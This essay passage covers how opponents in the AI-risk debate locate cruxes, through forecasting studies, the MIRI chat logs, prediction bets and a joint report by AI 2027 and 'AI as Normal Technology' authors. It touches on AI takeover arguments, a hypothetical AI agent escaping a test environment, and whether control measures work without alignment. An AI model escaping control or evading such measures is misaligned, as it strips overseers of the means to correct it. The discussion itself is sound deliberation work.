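People can also read "how worried would you be if X happened?" in two ways. They can take it to be about how X would change the risk, or about what they could learn about the world from X happening. A law regulating AI might reduce the danger, but if it passed, that might also mean something frightening had happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants read the question the second way. Two people looking for a double crux ought to agree on one reading before they accept an if-then statement, or they may accept the same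 sentence for opposite reasons.

The researchers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how a discussion between two people with moderate views would go. Picking people with extreme estimates should, if anything, exaggerate the convergence, because extreme estimates tend to move back towards the average when you ask again. The sceptics also had most of the extra reading and sessions with experts, so the study tested more thoroughly whether they would change their minds than whether the other side would.

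### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups didn't understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they had different worldviews that go beyond AI. The cruxes were weak, which is evidence that different expectations about what happens by 2030 aren't the main cause.

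They also found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everybody would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the other side expected fast progress, thought alignment was hard and worried about companies cutting corners.

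The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter noticed the omission under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's six premises, and if you accept it, you won't start by assuming that catastrophe is unlikely. The sceptics may have understood the other side's individual points without seeing why that side found them so convincing.

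Summarising an argument is also easier than predicting how the other person would apply it to a new case. Some participants said the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics. Still, it's hard to believe that a misunderstanding could last through 80 hours of work and explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

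### Similar totals over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance that at least one would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent. 80,000 Hours notes in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

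| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(Medians again, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100.)

The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at nearly all economically important mental work. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress on physical skills and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 per cent.

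Part of the agreement comes from adding up the chances of different outcomes. The sceptics gave a 4 per cent chance that people misusing AI would make life miserable by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2 per cent. For AI intentionally causing extinction by then, the sceptics gave 0.02 per cent and the concerned group 12 per cent, which is 600 times as high. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3023, and many participants said that their long-term figures deserved little confidence. Still, a concerned person who hears a sceptic say "0.1 per cent" would be wrong to conclude that the sceptic thinks AI is harmless.

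### Slow change and long arguments

Some of the disagreement came from assumptions the two groups held before they considered AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they thought the sudden end of humanity was very unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived, so they expected trouble when something more intelligent than us arrives. Both groups rely on history but choose different parts of it, and they can't settle which part is relevant with a forecasting question about 2030.

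The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter under the institute's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview, because if concerned people trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Trusting such arguments on every subject would at least be consistent, whether or not it was right. The institute would like to find out whether the difference also shows up in other debates, which would answer the objection.

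Another commenter thought the position itself might require long arguments. AI has never killed everybody, so a sceptic can point to the historical record and stop. Anybody who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps.

One commenter accepted this explanation but replied that it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them. The commenter thought that if an argument can't persuade smart people with a good forecasting record, that is a very strong sign it isn't good enough, and would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimate to even 1 or 2 per cent. The commenter also thought the concerned group had more at stake, since its members would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

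The forecasting record is weaker evidence than that commenter assumes. Superforecasters earned it mostly on political questions that were open for two years or less. In one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Success on such questions is very little evidence of how well they can judge an unprecedented event in 2090.

Ngo and Dai got stuck at the same point, on who has to prove what. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a distinction that may help. Its example is a six-sided die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. If somebody asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, four in six is reasonable. Demanding proof of danger is something like asking for the first number, and demanding proof of safety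 is something like asking for the second. If two people each gave both numbers, they might find that they agreed about the die.

### The questions since 2023

The question about evaluators could be answered yes at any time before 31 December 2030, but it can't be answered no until then. A yes requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, so an AI agent escaping from a test environment, for example, wouldn't be enough on its own. People on both sides might still reasonably change their estimates after such an escape, without waiting for the official answer.

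According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in an online guide, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that then happened. The entry is a secondhand summary on a minor site, so the exact figure needs some caution, but the underestimation fits one forecast that Rosenberg and colleagues report. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that one of its systems had reached the gold-medal standard.

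Perhaps the superforecasters should now raise their estimates of extinction, but by their own account this kind of progress was never a crux for them. When the sceptics were asked in 2023 to suppose that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. A sceptic can admit to being wrong about the speed of progress on benchmarks and still believe that it is very hard to kill everybody. The wrong forecasts are a stronger reason to doubt the group's judgement in general than to doubt any particular premise.

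### Choosing which premise to argue about

Two people with a premise map can do a rough version of these calculations in a few minutes. For each premise, they each write down three numbers: the chance that it is true, the chance of the conclusion if it is true, and the chance of the conclusion if it is false. They then look for a premise to which they give very different probabilities, but where learning the answer would change both their estimates of the conclusion in the same direction and by a similar amount. They should skip any premise they agree about, even if it seems the most important. If they would draw opposite conclusions from a premise, as with explosive growth, they should argue about what it implies before anybody collects evidence.

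People who disagree should find their own question instead of borrowing a famous crux, because the best question varied so much from person to person. For Ngo and Dai, a good question might have been whether people would trust AGIs enough to hand over their resources, since Ngo had raised this as an objection and Dai's conclusion seems to depend on it. They could have looked at how readily people hand over smaller decisions.

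If no premise would close more than a few per cent of the gap, another month of working through the list probably won't help. The two people can compare which parts of history they are relying on and what they would each accept as proof, or ask whether they need to agree on the probability. One sceptic in the study wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high". Somebody who wants that sceptic's support for a safety policy could discuss the policy without first resolving the 24-point difference.

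## Choosing the form of the exchange and who moderates it

When Dai sent Ngo three posts to choose from, he also offered to continue by email, text, audio or video. The medium affects how much work it takes to clear up a misunderstanding. Ngo asked once on the forum what "metaphilosophy" meant, and Dai never answered. On a call, Ngo could have interrupted to ask as soon as he stopped following.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use "grounding" to mean the work two people do to make sure they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Their paper *Grounding in Communication* (1991) lists eleven burdens of this work, including producing a message, waiting for a reply and repairing a mistake, and each is greater in some media than in others. Speech takes little effort and lets a listener object at once, but typing, though slower, lets both people reread the exact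 words and revise. People adjust to the medium. A speaker can put something roughly and fix it when the listener looks puzzled, whereas a letter writer has to be clear the first time because a correction takes days.

The same reasoning gives a rough guide to the usual ways of arguing about AI risk:

| Form | What is easy | What is hard | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Quoting exact words; outsiders can spot mistakes | Quick questions; backing down in front of an audience | Objections to a definite written claim |
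| Private shared document | Attaching a question to one sentence; trying out a half-formed objection | Letting later readers learn from the discussion | Finding the missing premises in a draft |
| Live chat | Asking what a word meant; searching the log | Long explanations; staying on one topic | Checking definitions and looking for cruxes |
| Recorded talk | Interrupting; hearing when someone is unsure | Checking wording; correcting a slip afterwards | Filling in missing background |
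| Staged debate | Showing an audience two opposed cases | Conceding a point | Introducing newcomers to a dispute |

In 2019, Dai asked on LessWrong why so much discussion was moving to private Google Docs. The AI safety drafts he saw there often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical public post, some from people who almost never wrote on the forums. He thought this was wasteful, because an author who disagreed with a comment could leave it out of the final version, and then nobody else would see the argument.

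Clark and Brennan's costs explain part of the move to private documents. A comment in the margin needs no introduction because it sits beside the sentence it discusses, and a foolish question is less embarrassing when only six people can read it. But each new reader of the published version may raise the same objection again, so a private document can reduce the number of exchanges its author has while increasing the total.

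A staged debate has the opposite problem, because the speakers are there to persuade the audience and have little reason to say what would change their own minds. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and the share fell by a few points afterwards. The organisers didn't poll the four speakers.

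### Sixteen minutes to a crux

In autumn 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried a mixture of these forms and published the results as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of informal and largely unedited logs. Yudkowsky argued with Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others by typing live on Discord, a chat service, and the logs show the minute each message arrived. Soares moderated the sessions with Ngo, and the two also kept running summaries in Google Docs, where other participants left comments.

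Ngo began the first session, on 5 September, by agreeing that it would be very hard for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work by then. Yudkowsky thought that whoever built AGI first would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from building a deadly one. Ngo suggested using the AGI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would need to be extremely well aligned before anyone could trust it with that job, and Ngo said, sixteen minutes into the conversation, that this seemed like a crux for him.

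Each then thought the other was missing something. Yudkowsky thought Ngo underestimated how much different abilities have in common. He said you can't train a system to drive red cars well without also making it able to drive blue ones. In his view, an AI that could do first-rate science would be able to plan a takeover for much the same reason. Ngo thought that people want power largely because evolution trained them for things like taking over a tribe, and that an AI trained to answer questions might not want it. He took GPT-3, then a leading language model, as some evidence for his view, because it could do some reasoning without being very "agentic".

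After about an hour, Ngo proposed looking at exactly what science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining that to people. He argued instead that anyone who doesn't know what two abilities share will overestimate how easily they can be separated, and that Ngo could correct for this without knowing the details. That may be true, but Ngo can't work out from it how large a correction to make. The trouble looks like a long inferential distance, which is hard to cross in messages of a few lines.

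### Three quick repairs and a change of topic

Smaller misunderstandings were much easier to fix. In the session of 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky cleared up three in about forty minutes.

Years before his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could become very powerful by repeatedly improving itself. Deep learning then produced powerful systems by a duller route, using more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along and make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed immediately and added that people should learn to say such premises out loud.

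Another was the word "miracle", which Ngo took to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening, so he hadn't treated Yudkowsky's remarks about holding one's mind open for a miracle as practical advice. When he searched the transcript and found the sentence, he saw that Yudkowsky had meant it as advice. A few messages later Ngo wrote that he was "now significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree". In a spoken conversation he would have had to rely on his memory of the sentence.

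The last misunderstanding was over the word "you". Yudkowsky had said that "you" can see a sense of honour as helping someone reach a goal. Ngo thought "you" meant the honourable person, but Yudkowsky meant an observer. They sorted it out in one exchange, most likely because both were at their keyboards.

None of this addressed the crux of the disagreement. Ngo then suggested that moving on to geopolitics might be more useful. Yudkowsky worried that the conversation had become too general and wanted to start from specific ideas that he could refute. Soares proposed organising the rest of the discussion around whether AI systems that aren't yet dangerous could do enough to end the period in which somebody might destroy the world with AI.

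### From chat to document

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so on 25 September he switched to sharing a document that set out his own, and other people commented in the margins. The clearest change of mind in these exchanges happened there, about how hard it would be for governments to restrict AI.

Yudkowsky wrote that a ban would be nothing like the ban on chemical weapons, because AI is profitable and other countries would have to shut down chip factories and computing clusters they wanted to keep. Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that it would be much harder, but pointed out that the whole world depends on a single supply chain for the most advanced chips. Nine days later, in his comments on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky said this had changed his view somewhat, and that controlling the chips might take international cooperation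 on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second.

Yudkowsky still doubted that the control would last, so he tested the claim by asking how long the rest of the world would take to replace ASML, the Dutch company that makes the essential machines, if aliens seized it. Shulman thought two years would be too short and ten would be enough, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable. On a narrow question, Shulman had offered a fact that Yudkowsky could check, and both had time to think between comments.

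Yudkowsky was less forthcoming in the same document about what today's systems lack. He said he had reasons not to win the debate by correctly listing the abilities that would turn something like GPT-3 into AGI, since the list might help somebody build it. Ngo asked how they could make progress without publishing anything dangerous. A private conversation would avoid some of that risk, but readers would have to take the outcome on trust. Withholding a premise, even for a good reason, also prevents the other side from examining it.

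### Looking for a test and not finding one

In a later session, which lasted almost four hours with a half-hour break, the two tried to find something they would predict differently. Ngo argued that AIs could become better at scientific research than people of low intelligence before they became AGI, and that it would then be odd for them to stall in the narrow gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky expected AIs without much general intelligence to stall before they matched even the people of low intelligence.

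Ngo called this a strong prediction and began to design an experiment to test whether somebody at the 10th percentile of intelligence, after studying an economics textbook for a month, would answer questions about inflation better than GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from one textbook, and that a fair test would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments and imitate them. He also thought they would learn very little about science from the result, because GPT-3 was rearranging sentences it had read.

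Ngo proposed a harder test, an AI that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do that too without being able to do science, unless it made good points that no professor had made before. Even well-reviewed scientific papers wouldn't be decisive for him, because he didn't trust the reviewers, and he found a news story about MIT students who had got computer-generated nonsense into journals. Ngo remarked that the two of them therefore made opposing predictions on few tests, and asked for a break because he didn't know where to take the conversation next.

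Yudkowsky's position was consistent, and he said he would be astonished if an AI invented nanotechnology by thinking trillions of shallow thoughts. But if that test went against him, the result would come very late.

After the break, they talked through what inventing nanotechnology would involve, and Ngo found the discussion fairly persuasive. He then predicted that AI could do mathematics by shallow methods, as it had with the game of Go. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, so Ngo concluded that they weren't finding strong disagreements there either, and they set the topic aside.

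### What the moderator did

The later session also has the best example of Soares's moderating. Yudkowsky had claimed that learning any details about how intelligence works would push people towards his view. Ngo answered that learning more about how humans came to differ from chimpanzees had pushed him the other way, and twice said he was confused. Yudkowsky kept offering new arguments about chimpanzees and computers. Soares then said he saw Ngo as asking Yudkowsky to either withdraw or clarify the general claim. A minute later Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to make the argument work for exactly what Ngo cared about, and Ngo replied, "Ah, I see."

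Soares worked with Yudkowsky and shared his pessimism, so he wasn't neutral. But he understood both positions and offered to make the case that Yudkowsky's central argument didn't apply. He proposed that Ngo paraphrase Yudkowsky's view while Yudkowsky flagged the parts that sounded wrong. Ngo said he wasn't sure he had learned much from the last round, and they didn't try it.

When Ngo suggested leaving nanotechnology, he said that going through the steps had made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, though he wasn't sure how much of this was a vague sense that "intelligence is magic". They talked for another hour, largely about whether governments could control AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. At the end, Ngo thought his next task was to come up with governance plans he was excited about, which would take a long time. Soares saw two large cruxes remaining: whether general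 intelligence quickly makes AI systems dangerous, and how easily people could end the period of danger without such systems. These are close to the crux from the first sixteen minutes and to the question Soares had proposed on 14 September.

Live chat was very good at locating the disagreement and clarifying what words meant, but nobody closed the gap that Yudkowsky had described in the first hour. Filling in background takes long explanations and exercises, and Yudkowsky said he didn't know which exercises to prescribe for one of his key concepts.

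Yudkowsky also criticized the format. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions, so in the log Yudkowsky seemed to be dodging them. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions, or if he had only answered questions. He also asked people not to write summaries that called any one argument his "main" one, because he spends the most time on whatever the other person doubts. The last log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), still begins with summaries of his debate with Ngo and comments on them.

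### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Two people who can't agree on what an argument shows can try betting on what will happen. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in the same series about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. Christiano expected a more gradual change than Yudkowsky did, and they continued the discussion with Cotra in a follow-up.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding a bet. Yudkowsky listed events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky might not collect until just before the end of the world. He also didn't expect a $10 trillion model until after people had faced the main danger.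 They looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that it would surprise him if it happened, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at under 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits. If the figures are taken as exactly 8 and 16, a gold medal would be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view and would earn him log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. No medal would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who trusted them equally at the start would favour Yudkowsky 2 to 1 after a medal, and Christiano about 1.1 to 1 after none. When a commenter objected that 2 to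 1 was far too strong, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

Even this question was loosely worded. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's competition. In the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, he tried to sort this out. Other readers argued over whether the problems hardest for people would be hardest for machines.

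After Google DeepMind's gold-medal result in July 2025, readers reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Yudkowsky had been closer, but he had apparently thought the medal unlikely too. One commenter sold shares in the market soon after it opened, when it stood at 58 per cent. Another thought most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent, so Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on a question where they disagreed less with each other than with the field.

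Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50. Writing down such large changes beforehand was probably the most useful part of the exercise. But he also said that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It would also show little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on theorem proving. He wrote that there were plenty of better questions, but they couldn't find one they disagreed on. When the result came in, one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

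*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a separate bet with Michael Vassar, for which the two sides named Zvi Mowshowitz to adjudicate if they disagreed about the outcome. Vassar asked how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs. An adjudicator can decide who won, but the loser still has to work out which belief was wrong, and it helps to have named that belief before betting.

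### Clarifications that made things worse

Dai took part in a much less successful exchange in November 2025. *The problem of graceful deference* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that everyone has to defer to others on many questions, but should admit when they do. TsviBT, a LessWrong user, wished he had told people in 2016 that he worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. He called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but thought that deferring to him had done harm.

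Dai replied with a list of what he considered Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes. He said that people planning a career in AI safety could have become experts on these questions instead of deferring. TsviBT suggested that Dai had misread him. In his next reply, TsviBT said he still had that impression and asked what interested Dai about the topic. Dai said that TsviBT seemed to be justifying deference to Yudkowsky. TsviBT answered that Dai was "totally hallucinating this" and that the post was a complaint about deference.

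In the fourth exchange, Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood, quoted a sentence that had misled him ("We don't have to stop deferring"), and asked why people had deferred so much. TsviBT called this a good question but off-topic, answered some of it, and banned Dai from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension". TsviBT later added a note saying he no longer thought this description was fair.

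In *The Charge of the Hobby Horse*, TsviBT (2025) then tried to explain the ban. The title is his name for a commenter inventing a disagreement with an author to bring up a favourite subject. Dai said this misrepresented him, because he had admitted his mistake and proposed a new topic that TsviBT was free to ignore. TsviBT said the ban was for the whole pattern, not the last comment. He declined Dai's request to remove or anonymise the example, but added a link to Dai's comment. Dai wrote that the episode had given him a large aversion to engaging with TsviBT, and stopped. TsviBT later said he had overreacted somewhat, but he kept the example.

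The clarifications failed partly because the subject kept changing. The two began with what TsviBT believed about deference, then moved to what Dai's comments had meant, the reason for the ban, and finally whether the post had described Dai fairly. By the end they were arguing about each other's conduct, and neither could drop the subject without seeming to accept the other's account.

The commenter Zack M. Davis pointed out that there was a real disagreement underneath. TsviBT's main advice was to be open about deferring, while Dai thought many people could simply have not deferred. They might have discovered this in the first exchange by discussing a test case, such as whether a newcomer in 2016 should have relied on Yudkowsky's judgement about what to work on. TsviBT had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer, so he and Dai might well have agreed on the advice but disagreed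 about how many people could follow it.

The public setting made it harder to back down. Dai's first comment had received a lot of votes, and TsviBT called the voters cowardly. Ngo and Yudkowsky had similar moments, such as when Yudkowsky said Ngo was misinterpreting Yudkowsky's old arguments in a way he had seen before. But no crowd voted on each of their messages, and they had a moderator.

Ben Pace, one of the forum's moderators, advised Dai and TsviBT to write at most one more comment each and move on. He thought a private conversation with a neutral third person they both respected was more likely to resolve anything. Dai also favoured mediation, but wanted it to happen before a ban, because he thought banning first made any later conversation much harder.

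### An arbiter with authority

Psychologists have more experience with third parties. In 2001 Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published an adversarial collaboration with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about an error in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that the error would disappear if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. He also suspected that wording explained part of the earlier results, because some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone who was either.

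An arbiter in this design does more than Soares did, deciding the details of a study when the two sides can't agree on them. The two sides agree on an experiment and say beforehand what each result would mean. They also accept that the first study probably won't settle the matter, so each side may propose another. Setting these terms in advance stops the losing side from doing what it usually does, which is to find a flaw in the experiment once the results are in. It didn't bring full agreement in 2001, when Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted some of the results differently.

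A later case went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Mellers's help and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people, so both earlier reports were partly right. That kind of success depends on data that both sides accept, and Ngo and Yudkowsky spent an afternoon looking for such data without finding any. In a dispute about AI risk, an arbiter could at least decide what a question means before anyone forecasts it. Such a ruling on "escape being switched off" would have helped the forecasting institute's participants.

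### Machines as mediators

Good mediators are scarce and have to read everything, so researchers have tried using language models as mediators. The best-known test used the "Habermas Machine", a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*.

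Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express what they share, a second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best predicted support across the group. Members then criticise it, and the language model revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views also tended to move closer together.

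A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and people can endorse the same statement while understanding it differently. The system chooses drafts for their predicted support, which gives vague wording an advantage. For example, Dai, Ngo and the head of every AI company would all endorse "AI should be developed safely". The researchers' best answer to worries about false consensus is that successful statements included dissenters' views while still respecting the majority. But they didn't ask members to predict one another's answers to a new case, which would have tested understanding directly.

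A biased model is a more serious problem, because models can change minds. In another 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The model in that study was arguing for the truth, but an equally persuasive mediator with a slight bias could lead two people to agree on a wrong conclusion without either noticing. When the subject is AI risk, the model's maker may also have a financial interest in the answer.

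Giving the model a narrower job can reduce this danger. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 people chat about gun control, each with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, a model suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase one person's messages, and that person could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. The partners of people who got suggestions reported better conversations and more respect for the other side's right to its views. Opinions on gun control didn't measurably change, which suggests that a model can help people with a conversation without steering them to a conclusion.

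Ngo and Yudkowsky could similarly have used a model to find every use of "miracle" in the transcript and identify what each of them meant by it. They could have checked its answer against the transcript in a minute. To check a model's judgment of which of them was right about general intelligence, they would have had to return to the original argument.

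## Writing a joint report

A joint report is a text signed by both sides of a dispute that states what they agree on, what they don't, and why. Suppose two people have worked through a dispute, and fifty others read about it later. If each reader raises two objections that the pair have already settled, and each objection takes three exchanges, the total is 300 exchanges, most of which a joint report could prevent.

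A joint report also commits its signers to the meanings they agreed on, and a signer who wants to reopen a settled point has to explain what has changed. Without a report, either person can slip back into an old use of "safe" six months later, probably without noticing.

The report should start with definitions, because every later sentence depends on them. The agreed claims come next, each with any date or condition it needs. For example, Alice and Bob were arguing about a rule requiring outsiders to test AI models before release. They agreed that the rule would be worth having if competition made companies' own testing worse, and they should include that condition when they write down the claim.

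The report then lists the disputed claims, with each side's reason. Each person writes their own reason, and the other applies it to a new case to check that they've understood it. Bob might write that companies test carefully because they would lose customers after a public failure. Then each person says what would change their mind, in enough detail that a stranger could tell whether it had happened. Bob might change his mind if two companies cut their testing time after a rival announced a release date. The report ends with a date on which both will reread it and decide whether they would still sign it.

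### How five opponents came to write one text

The best public example grew out of two pieces published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence soon follows. Two weeks later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

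Kokotajlo debated Narayanan and Kapoor separately in public, and Lifland debated Kapoor. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's side, the AI Futures Project also published a long criticism, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that "speculative" risks deserve low priority, and that we shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough.

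In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined to answer their critics point by point because they felt the critics mostly talked past them. For example, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to think evolution on the African savannah had made people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They read his reply several times and still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him. If both sides had defined "human ability" first, they could have gone straight to whether expert teams with good software can keep up with AI.

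In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint text from his conversations with all five. They rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

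An outsider wrote the draft, which probably helped because neither side had to begin by defending its own wording. Narayanan and Kapoor had also come to prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten in a year. Participants talked in private and edited the conversation before publishing it, which made it easier to ask stupid questions.

### What they agreed on, and until when

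The five define "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper. Many of the 11 agreed claims hold only until such systems exist:

| Agreed claim | Date or condition | Does it depend on strong AGI not having arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology | Before strong AGI | Yes |
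| Strong AGI would not be a normal technology | If people develop and deploy it within the next decade | No, it is about strong AGI |
| AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | In the next few years; possibly on all those in certain company reports by 2027 or 2028 | No |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | End of 2029 for the tasks; before 2029 for strong AGI | Yes |
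| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | None | No, but it is only a minimum |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Current systems and the current trajectory | Partly |
| AI should not control critical systems | Current systems | Partly |
| Transparency, auditing and protection for whistleblowers are beneficial | None | No |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None | No |
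| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Not as fast as possible | They don't specify |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | None | No |

The first two rows replace a quarrel about the word "normal" with two if-then statements that everybody accepts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen concede that automating one part of AI research won't dramatically speed up the whole process before strong AGI, because some other part will hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Readers of the two original essays might not have expected such a large concession.

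The definition still leaves room to disagree about whether a given system is strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together, so nobody could create it just by building a larger language model in a lab. Suppose a company announces a system in 2028 that beats experts on every test. Kokotajlo could call it strong AGI immediately, while Narayanan could say nobody will know until it has worked in the world for some time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which qualifies the first row.

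The policy claims further down also depend on the qualifier. All five would keep today's AI away from nuclear weapons and government decisions. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once the systems have been rigorously proven to be aligned or under adequate control.

The five also list what they still dispute:

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
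|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively | Not soon |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Less than they seem to, but some are important evidence of how close we are to automated AI research | Little about how easy a job is to automate; people will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
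| Are other controls enough without alignment? | For weaker systems, but they will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman | They will help manage the effects of AI |
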